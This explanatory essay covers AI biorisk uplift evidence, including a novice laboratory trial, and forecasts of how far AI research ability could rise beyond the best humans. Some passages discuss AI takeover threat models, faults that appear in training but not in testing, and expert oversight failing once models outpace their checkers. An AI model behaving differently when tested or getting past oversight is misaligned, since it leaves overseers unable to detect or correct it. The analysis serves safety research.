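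Amodei argues that people are fairly safe from biological attacks because few of those who want to kill on a large scale are able to. To use invented numbers, suppose one person in a million has the motive and 30,000 people in the world have the skill. If motive and skill are unrelated, we would expect 0.03 people to have both. If AI gives the skill to 100 million people, we would expect 100. Amodei suspects that motive and skill are negatively related at present, because a trained virologist usually has a good career to lose, but AI would break that connection.

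He thinks the best objection is that people with the motive may still not act. A biological attack could infect the attacker, and months of careful work would take more patience than most disturbed people have. He calls this flimsy protection, because it fails if even one of these rare people carries out an attack.

Developers' safety policies distinguish between known weapons and new ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rates a model's biological and chemical abilities as "High" if the model could meaningfully help novices with a basic technical background to create known threats, and as "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. An AI well below the top of the human range could help a novice with a known weapon, because that only takes knowledge specialists already have. To help an expert design a new weapon, an AI would have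 to contribute something the expert couldn't, which requires exceeding leading experts in at least part of their field.

Amodei gives examples of both. He writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, and that the company added stronger protections starting with Claude Opus 4. His example of a new danger is "mirror life", organisms made from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Existing life might be unable to break these organisms down. Scientists warned in 2024 that researchers might be able to create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades, and Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than today's might shorten that time.

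The largest laboratory trial of novices found that AI helped them less than its test scores would suggest. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The novices spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

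Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have helped modestly or not at all, but it probably didn't triple the chance of success. But the people with AI tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

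This interval includes the doubling that Amodei mentions but not the tripling, though Anthropic's tests and the trial may not have measured the same thing. The trial also left a lot of uncertainty because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

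Novices gained little from the models, even though models do better than experts on many written biology tests. Experts write those tests in technical language, and an expert using a model can often tell when it is wrong, while a novice may not notice the mistake or know what to ask next. Some participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% never uploaded a picture. But the heaviest users did no better at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

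A real attacker would face problems the trial left out, such as getting materials and setting up a laboratory. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. Most participants were undergraduates, half of them in biological subjects, so the trial can't show how much AI helps the median adult.

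### Whether a wide range buys time

A wide human range can seem like good news to people who worry about losing control of AI. AI might become economically important near the middle of the range but be able to overpower governments only at the top or beyond it. If those two points are far apart, developers will have years to correct their safety methods on AI that is useful enough to study seriously but too weak to cause a catastrophe.

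Suppose AI takes five years to get from the middle to the top of the human range, and developers need six months to release a model, find its faults and correct their methods. They can do this ten times, and if they remove half of the remaining faults each time, about a thousandth will be left. If AI takes one year instead, they can do it only twice, and a quarter will be left. On several tasks, general-purpose models have already gone from the middle to near the top in a year or two, so a wide range doesn't guarantee many rounds of correction.

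The argument also assumes that the faults appear in the weaker models. Amodei warns that some may arise during training but not show up in testing or small-scale use, because models behave differently in different circumstances. Some safety methods may also work until AI reaches the top of the range and then fail. For example, having experts check a model's work becomes unreliable once they can't follow it, so years of success with weaker models wouldn't show that the method was safe for stronger ones.

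Another objection is that AI's uneven abilities could make it dangerous before it is generally able. An AI that is excellent at breaking into computers could do great damage even if it were too unreliable to work as a secretary. OpenAI already restricts access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, and Amodei reports that criminals or governments have used AI to lead large cyberattacks, including for state-sponsored espionage. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* suggests that an AI could also use other AIs for the things it can't do.

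How much this matters depends on how many abilities a particular harm requires. If any one of ten abilities is enough, the harm becomes possible when AI acquires the first, but if all ten are needed, it becomes possible only when AI acquires the last. A cyberattack requires far fewer abilities than taking over the world without human help, which probably requires a great many, including running power stations and factories. Uneven abilities may therefore give people more time before AI could take over.

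Misuse leaves the least time to prepare, because the user can supply the abilities the AI lacks. An AI that can't handle a test tube, open a bank account or drive a van may be harmless by itself, but a person who wants to use it as a weapon can do all three.

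## Forecasting progress beyond the best humans from differences among humans

Forecasters have no human to compare a superhuman AI with, so some of them extend the human scale upwards. They estimate how much better the best researcher is than the median one, treat that gap as a unit, and work out how many units beyond the best researcher AI might get, and how fast. They mostly apply this method to AI research, because an AI that is good at it can speed up the development of its successors.

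### The median-to-best gap as a unit

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used this unit in *Takeoff Forecast* to forecast what would happen once AI could do all of an AI company's programming. They published it in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. For each milestone, the table shows how many times faster than unaided humans OpenBrain would improve its software, and how long unaided humans with the same computers would need to reach the next milestone.

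| Milestone | Compared with people | Speed of software research (unaided humans = 1) | Time to the next milestone for unaided humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the best programmer in AI research | 5 | About 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best AI researcher | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the median-to-best gap | 250 | 95 years |
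| Artificial superintelligence | Far exceeds the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 | |

The coder and both researchers must also work 30 times as fast as the best human, with 30 copies of each running for every human researcher at the company.

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the gap between the median researcher and the best one in logarithms, so each further gap multiplies ability by the same factor. If the best researcher is three times as good as the median one, an AI two gaps above the best is nine times as good as the best.

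To estimate the real ratio, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times overall and 3.25 times for research taste alone, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from their results. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the lower figure because they expect engineering to be plentiful by then. Two gaps multiply to 3.25², or about 10.6, which raises the speed of research from 25 times to roughly 250 times.

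The 19 years come from a separate calculation, which assumes that it takes ten years' worth of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and five more to match its best researcher. Crossing the gap between those two therefore multiplies the total by 1.5. If every later gap multiplies it by the same factor, two more gaps take the total from 15 years to 15 × 1.5², or 33.75, which is about 19 more years of human work. AI that speeds research up 25 times at the start and 250 times at the end would do that work in about four months.

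The forecast depends heavily on how long AI takes to get from the median researcher to the best. If that took one year of human work instead of five, crossing the two further gaps would take 2.3 years. If it took 25 years, crossing them would take nearly 400. This range is close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years. Neither the ten years nor the five was measured, and they later added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

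### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

Lifland and Kokotajlo replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model's three stages, AI first takes over the coding, then matches the best human researcher's taste, and then improves itself without human help. Taste matters most in the last stage, because the company's computing power for experiments limits the gains from faster coding.

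The model assumes that research taste among the company's human researchers is log-normal. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs above the median, has a taste of 3.7. For someone s SDs above the median,

taste = 3.7^(s / 3.1)

An AI's position on this scale rises with effective compute, which is training computation adjusted upward for better algorithms. A new method that gets the same result from a tenth of the computation raises effective compute tenfold. Each tenfold rise moves the AI up by a fixed number of SDs, about 1.35 at the model's median settings.

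A superintelligent AI researcher is again twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median, this time in SDs. That puts it 3 × 3.1, or 9.3, SDs above the median, with taste 3.7³, or about 51, times the median. The same definition would require 1.5³, or about 3.4, times the median if the best researcher were 1.5 times as good as the median one, and 1,000 times if the best were ten times as good. Two forecasters who agree on the date of a "superintelligent AI researcher" can therefore expect machines of very different ability.

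The AI Futures Project defines an AI's position by imagining researchers sampled from endless parallel Earths and asking what share of them the AI would beat. On a normal curve, about one researcher in 10²⁰ is at least 9.3 SDs above the median, but only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. Human brains presumably can't vary that much, so the 9.3 SD figure extends the curve beyond any possible person.

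### What a wider range does to speed

On the modellers' median settings, better taste alone would not make progress accelerate. Each doubling of effective compute raises the AI's taste by about 19%, but good ideas also get harder to find, so after each doubling it takes about 24% more research effort to keep software improving at the same rate. Because taste improves by less than the required effort grows, every doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before.

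This result depends heavily on the assumed width of the human range. The next table varies only the ratio of the best researcher to the median one and holds constant the number of SDs that AI gains from each doubling of effective compute.

| Best ÷ median | Taste of a superintelligent AI researcher (median human = 1) | Rise in taste per doubling of effective compute | Time for each doubling of research speed, compared with the previous one |
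|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 5% | 8.6 times as long |
| 3.7 | 51 | 19% | 1.2 times as long |
| 10 | 1,000 | 35% | 0.8 times as long |

Progress from taste alone starts to accelerate at a ratio of about 5.3, so a wide human range makes takeoff faster in this model. Grace, by contrast, expected AI to cross a wide range slowly.

They disagree because the model takes the AI's pace in SDs as given. The AI Futures Project estimated that pace from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. If AI gains a fixed number of SDs in a given time, each SD is a larger improvement when people differ more. If AI instead gains a fixed percentage in taste, a wider range leaves its speed unchanged and only puts the milestone further away. Which of these is right depends on whether AI progress follows the human distribution, and there is no obvious reason why the gains from engineers'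 work should scale with how much people vary.

As well as using the median settings, the modellers ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Taste alone made progress accelerate in 38% of the runs, and in 17% of them progress accelerated at least as strongly as in the AI 2027 forecast, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take a little over three years at that rate, compared with 26 years if each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

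The full model predicts faster progress than the 26 years suggest, because it also lets the company buy more computers and keep improving its coding. With Lifland's settings, it gave a 26% chance that AI would go from automating all of a company's coding to superintelligence within a year. He raised this to 30% after considering things the model leaves out, such as AI that designs and builds hardware.

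The 2026 updates changed the forecast dates more than the forecasting method. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the success of coding agents. Neither shows how much better than people AI could become.

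An August update from the AI Futures Project changed the inputs for taste. Lifland raised the ratio of the best researcher to the median from 3.7 to 4, and the rate at which AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Kokotajlo used 4 and 3, and their colleague Brendan Halstead used 4.35 and 2.69. If everything else had stayed at December's median settings, taste would now rise with each doubling of effective compute by about 22% on Lifland's figures, 28% on Halstead's and 30% on Kokotajlo's. Research effort has to rise by 24% per doubling to keep progress from slowing, so progress would slow down on Lifland's figures and speed up on the other two, even though the three work together and hold similar views.

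The same update modelled training runs explicitly, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower because a company can't benefit from a better training method until it has trained a model with it.

### Standard deviations per order of magnitude

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate directly how fast the AI would improve. He expected effective compute to grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI takes over all AI research, if the company goes as fast as possible. He guessed that each tenfold increase could simultaneously provide about three times as many copies of the AI, 1.25 times the speed and 1.2 standard deviations more ability within a profession.

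Six orders of magnitude therefore add 7.2 SDs. Greenblatt's example is a field of two million people, in which the best person is about five SDs above the median. An AI that starts slightly below that person ends the year about 11 SDs above the median. During the year, the number of copies rises from 20,000 to 20 million, and their speed rises from 50 to 200 times a human's. Greenblatt puts a company's median researcher 1.5 SDs above the field's median and its best few researchers 4.5 SDs above it, a gap of 3 SDs. Two more gaps of that size would reach 10.5 SDs, so on his figures AI would pass the AI Futures Project's milestone within the year.

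In Greenblatt's alternative, each order of magnitude improves the AI's rank twentyfold, for example from 1,000th in the field to 50th. A gain of 1.2 SDs would instead take it from 1,000th to about 7th. The difference becomes much larger above the human range. After six orders of magnitude, the AI would be as good a researcher as the best person on ten million Earths under the rank version, and as good as the best on roughly 10²¹ Earths under the SD version.

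Greenblatt prefers standard deviations (SDs) overall, but thinks ranks may be more accurate close to the best humans, because machines have historically taken longer there than a steady gain in SDs would predict. Further above the best humans, he thinks ranks predict progress that is too slow. For example, he believes the best Go program anyone could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

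His evidence for 1.2 SDs comes from four places, and they don't agree well:

| Evidence | SDs per order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five exams | About 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero during training | 2 to 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

GPT-4 scored an average of 1.2 SDs higher than GPT-3.5 on the exams, with gaps ranging from 0.5 SDs (the SAT) to 1.9 SDs (advanced school calculus). Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude. However, these SDs measure the spread among people who take the exams, and he applies them to people within a profession. AI researchers are a selected group who probably differ less in general ability than exam takers do, so one SD among exam takers could equal two among researchers.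 He calls this part of the method messy but doubts that it matters much compared with the other errors.

The estimate from the contest results depends on what counts as compute. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much as o1, but in Greenblatt's comparison this figure covers only reinforcement learning. Suppose each model used one unit of compute for its earlier training on text, and reinforcement learning used 0.1 units for o1 and one unit for o3. Total compute then grew from 1.1 units to 2, about a quarter of an order of magnitude, so a gain of one SD implies almost four SDs per order of magnitude. When a reader raised this objection, Greenblatt replied that the error is probably mild because reinforcement learning drives most of the improvement on these contests.

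For AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learnt only by playing against itself, he took the figures from a published training curve. Between hours 15 and 40, the program rose from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to above the best, a gain of perhaps 1.9 SDs for less than three times the computation. That implies about four SDs per tenfold increase in computation. But a program can seem to improve unusually fast within a single training run, and the larger final version apparently needed more computation to reach the same levels.

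The estimate from brains uses the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence. If one SD of brain size is 12% more volume and adds 0.3 SDs of IQ, a tenfold increase in brain size is 20 SDs and adds 6 SDs of IQ. If making a model ten times as large took a hundred times the computation, as it does when developers increase the training data along with the model, ten times the computation would add only about 3 SDs. The same kind of extrapolation fails badly for chimpanzees, so it deserves little weight here. Greenblatt gives it some weight, which raises his estimate.

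He also has a check that doesn't use compute. Suppose AI takes two years of ordinary progress to get from the median employee of an AI company to the best few, and automated research then produces five years of ordinary progress in one year. In that year, AI would gain 2.5 times the gap between the median employee and the best few. If that gap is three SDs, the gain is 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 from his main method. But if AI crossed the gap in one calendar year while already speeding up research threefold, the crossing represents three years of ordinary progress, and AI would gain only 1.7 times the gap. Nobody can apply this check properly until AI has crossed that part of the range.

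Greenblatt introduces the whole argument as "more speculative and confusing" than his usual posts. He uses 1.2 to mean a value a bit above 1, with huge error bars.

### Turning better researchers into more researchers

Tom Davidson, who has built several models of AI takeoff, converts researchers' quality into an equivalent number of researchers. In his illustration, a researcher one standard deviation (SD) better than another is worth three of the other, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If both ratios hold for every further SD, researchers who are five SDs better are worth 243 times as many ordinary ones and make progress 7.6 times as fast.

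His model assumes that enough average people could replace a great genius, which he knows is false. It also assumes that extra researchers keep helping, however many there are, which is just as unrealistic. He hopes the two errors roughly cancel. The method requires only that each SD increase speed by the same percentage as the last, which is the AI Futures Model's assumption in another form.

Davidson's median settings imply that ten times the effective training compute makes researchers' progress 4 times as fast. He then recalculated the figure from the survey of eight people and Greenblatt's SDs per order of magnitude. He first got 1.5, using the 2.5-fold gain from replacing a company's actual staff with its best people. After a reader pointed out that he should use the 6.25-fold gain from replacing median people, he got 2.2. Over six orders of magnitude of compute, a factor of 4 compounds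 to about 4,100 and a factor of 2.2 to about 110.

Davidson thought the gap might mean he had given too much weight to quality. But in his model, a figure of 2.2 would mean that doubling the compute used to train an AI helps less than running twice as many copies of the old one, which seemed wrong to him. Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs also leave out the gains in copies and speed from the same compute, so the figure for quality alone should be somewhat higher than 2.2. The reader thought 4 was within a reasonable margin of error, which is true mainly because the margin is so wide.

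All these calculations rely on the same few small surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, who had to guess about hypothetical companies staffed entirely by researchers at the level of the best or the median. Replacing everyone at once is also different from adding one outstanding person. A company's best researcher may be valuable partly because less able colleagues carry out his or her ideas, and a hundred people with strong ideas might argue about which to try. AI companies pay their top researchers far more than the rest, which offers some support for the estimates, but salaries also reflect what rivals would offer.

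The measured output of scientists is more solid evidence, though it also reflects luck and position. A physicist at the 99th percentile has 7.5 times as many total citations as the median physicist, so ratios of 3 to 6 aren't unreasonably high. But these ratios compare two points within the human range, and the forecasts need the value of points outside it.

### Whether the returns continue above the best human

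Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the human distribution of research taste shows no sign of levelling off at the top. It would be a strange coincidence if the best person so far were exactly at the ceiling. They guess that there is about as much room above the best researchers as there is between the best and their ordinary peers, by loose analogy with the rule that something that has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. They call this guess highly speculative. They themselves think there is even more room, enough for at least a thousandfold improvement from choosing experiments better.

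In a later survey of twelve people, the estimated gain in taste per standard deviation was about the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. This supports the idea that returns stay steady within the human range, although twelve guesses can't rule out moderate flattening among the best researchers.

Even perfect evidence of this kind would be little help in estimating the ceiling. Suppose taste is only the ability to pick experiments that will work, and the median researcher's experiments work 10% of the time. The best researcher, at 3.7 times the median, would succeed 37% of the time. The maximum is 100%, which is ten times the median and only 2.7 times the best researcher's rate. Returns would look undiminished up to the top of the human range but stop soon afterwards, and an AI at 51 times the median would be impossible.

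To get past that limit, an AI would need to think of experiments that yield more information when they work, or learn the same things from experiments that use fewer resources. Kokotajlo and Lifland have something like this in mind, since they describe an AI with ten times the taste as needing a tenth of the resources for the same progress. That seems plausible when a small test can stand in for a large one, but less so for questions about how a method behaves in the largest training runs, which eventually require a large run to answer.

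A commenter on Davidson's work gave a reason to expect rising returns to ability. The best human researcher competes with many people who are nearly as good and find most of the same ideas. An AI clearly better than everyone would have no such competitors, and would find many ideas that were easy for it but nearly impossible for anyone before it. Davidson found the argument interesting and suggested looking for this effect among people by comparing the tenth-best researcher with the best. He guessed that the gap would be larger than the usual trend implies. But the advantage may be brief, because if a million copies of the AI all find the same ideas easy, they will soon use them up.

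Another argument for high returns is that Davidson's measure of progress is incomplete. He has mostly measured how much less computation new methods need to match an old AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses abilities that old methods couldn't have reached with any amount of computation. Magnus Carlsen, they say, could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the best programs. This shows that some abilities are out of reach for a given kind of mind, but not how valuable they are in AI research, since research has no opponent to beat and a slightly better decision may bring only a slightly better result.

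Greenblatt relies on extrapolation himself, but he warns that returns could fall sharply just beyond the human range without any sign of it inside the range. By the end of his imagined year, the AI is further above the best human than the best human is above the median, so the extrapolation spans a wider range than the data.

### Limits set by experiments

Experiments may hold research back however good the researchers are. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their present speed. They lowered this to 40% for leading companies, whose research uses more computation. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their thinking, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that such researchers would make progress about 7 times as fast,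 not 30. (The arithmetic gives a figure nearer 8.)

This is a large loss, but better taste could partly make up for it. A common objection to fast takeoff is that if some task takes 10% of research time and AI can't speed it up, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that this limit applies to doing the same research faster. Suppose running experiments takes half of all research time and nobody can shorten it. If the AI chooses experiments that are each worth five times as much, progress is five times as fast even though nothing takes less time. The answer is correct, but it makes the forecast depend even more on the assumption that taste can keep improving.

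Erdil and Barnett, two researchers at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, expect experiments to be the tighter limit. As Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise their view, each doubling of total research effort probably yields roughly one doubling of AI's research ability, or less, once the need for data and experiments is taken into account. Automated research would then improve efficiency less than tenfold before it slowed down. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own forecast implies about four doublings for each doubling of effort, while Davidson's best guess fell from two to 1.2. These researchers have read each other's work and still differ by a factor of four, so a simple mistake is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

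Taste itself may depend on experiments. A commenter on the AI Futures Model argued that researchers acquire taste by seeing many experiments succeed and fail, and that it goes out of date as a field moves on to new methods. Once an AI had absorbed the lessons of every published paper, its taste would improve only as fast as new results arrived, and faster progress would make its old experience obsolete sooner. In the AI Futures Model, taste instead rises steadily with effective compute. Halstead's forecast allowed for unknown delays of this general kind. In a randomly chosen quarter of his simulated futures, the last stretch, from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, had to take at least six months.

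### AI research taste in 2026

Researchers have begun to test AI's research taste directly. In the August update, Halstead reported preliminary results from a then-unpublished test by P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimates of how quickly AI taste improves and how much the best researchers differ from the median because of these results.

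The account is second-hand, and how much the result means depends on who the experts were and what the tasks were. An AI level with a company's median researcher would still have the whole gap between the median and the best researcher left to close. Predicting which of two experiments worked is easy to check, while choosing a direction for six months of research is not. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and did badly at the open-ended part of research. The results may differ because Opus 5 is a better model, or because AI is much better at judging experiments that someone else has thought of than at deciding what to work on.

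A test scored against human experts also becomes less useful once AI passes all of them. To measure the returns to greater ability above the human range, researchers would need to give several AI models of different ability the same computing power and the same open problem, then compare how far each one gets. If the gain from one model to the next stayed as large after the models passed the best researchers as it was before, that would support the forecasts much better than any survey of people can.
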